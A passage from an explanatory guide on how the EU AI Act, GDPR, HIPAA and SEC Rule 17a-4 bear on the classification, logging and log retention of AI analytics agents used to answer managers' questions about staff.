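The exemption for attendance reports comes from the European Commission's *Employment* page of examples. The first two classifications apply the draft's general rules to call handling. The final guidelines may differ from the draft.

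One agent could perform all four tasks, depending on what the manager types. The classification depends on the intended purpose that the system's provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that doesn't want its agent to be high-risk should state in those documents that the agent is not for evaluating workers, and it can have the wrapper refuse to return figures for individuals. Splitting the work between several agents would not help, because the guidelines treat agents that act together for a high-risk purpose as one system.

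The rules cover an agent already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must make their existing high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Companies often change the models and tools behind their agents, so they shouldn't rely on older agents staying exempt.

### What the AI Act requires of a log

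The Act does not specify most of what the log must contain. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the log to record events that help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems. Technical standards are meant to fill in the details, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management, so there is still no official EU standard for what an agent's log must contain.

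*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and tool calls won't be enough for high-risk work, because many failures arise from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. For an analytics agent, the log might also need to show whether the manager opened the provenance panel or questioned the figure. Such records would help an auditor, but keeping them would also mean monitoring the manager. If the company used an AI system to judge managers by these records, that system could be high-risk too.

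Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly one on data protection, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text). Organisations that use these systems have the same duty (explained by the German data-protection site datenschutz notizen). A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both a provider and a user.

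Six months is a minimum and can be too short for an audit. If a company deleted its logs after exactly six months, then on 2 May it would lose the record of an answer given on 2 November, possibly before the annual audit. The EU's AI Office can also order companies under its supervision to keep any data it considers necessary to assess compliance, so a company needs a way to suspend automatic deletion.

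### Privacy and record-keeping laws that apply without the AI Act

The GDPR applies to logs that contain personal data, whether or not the AI Act does. It requires the company to collect only the data necessary for its purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It sets no fixed period, so the company has to choose one and justify it. A single period for the whole log is hard to justify, because the typed question about Jordan's sick leave may be needed for a few weeks, while the totals behind a published figure may be needed until the accounts have been audited.

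US rules depend on the industry. The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, health insurers and many of their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. It sets no retention period for activity logs, but it requires organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years. Many keep their logs for the same period. The rule would cover an agent that queries patient records, even if the agent only counted appointments.

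Securities firms have stricter duties. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers and dealers to keep many kinds of business record for three or six years. An agent's log could count as such a record if it holds the firm's business communications. Under amendments adopted in 2022, firms can keep electronic records either in storage that prevents rewriting and erasure, or in a system whose audit trail can recreate any record that someone changed or deleted. A hash chain alone would not satisfy the second option, because it can show that a record has changed but can't restore the original.
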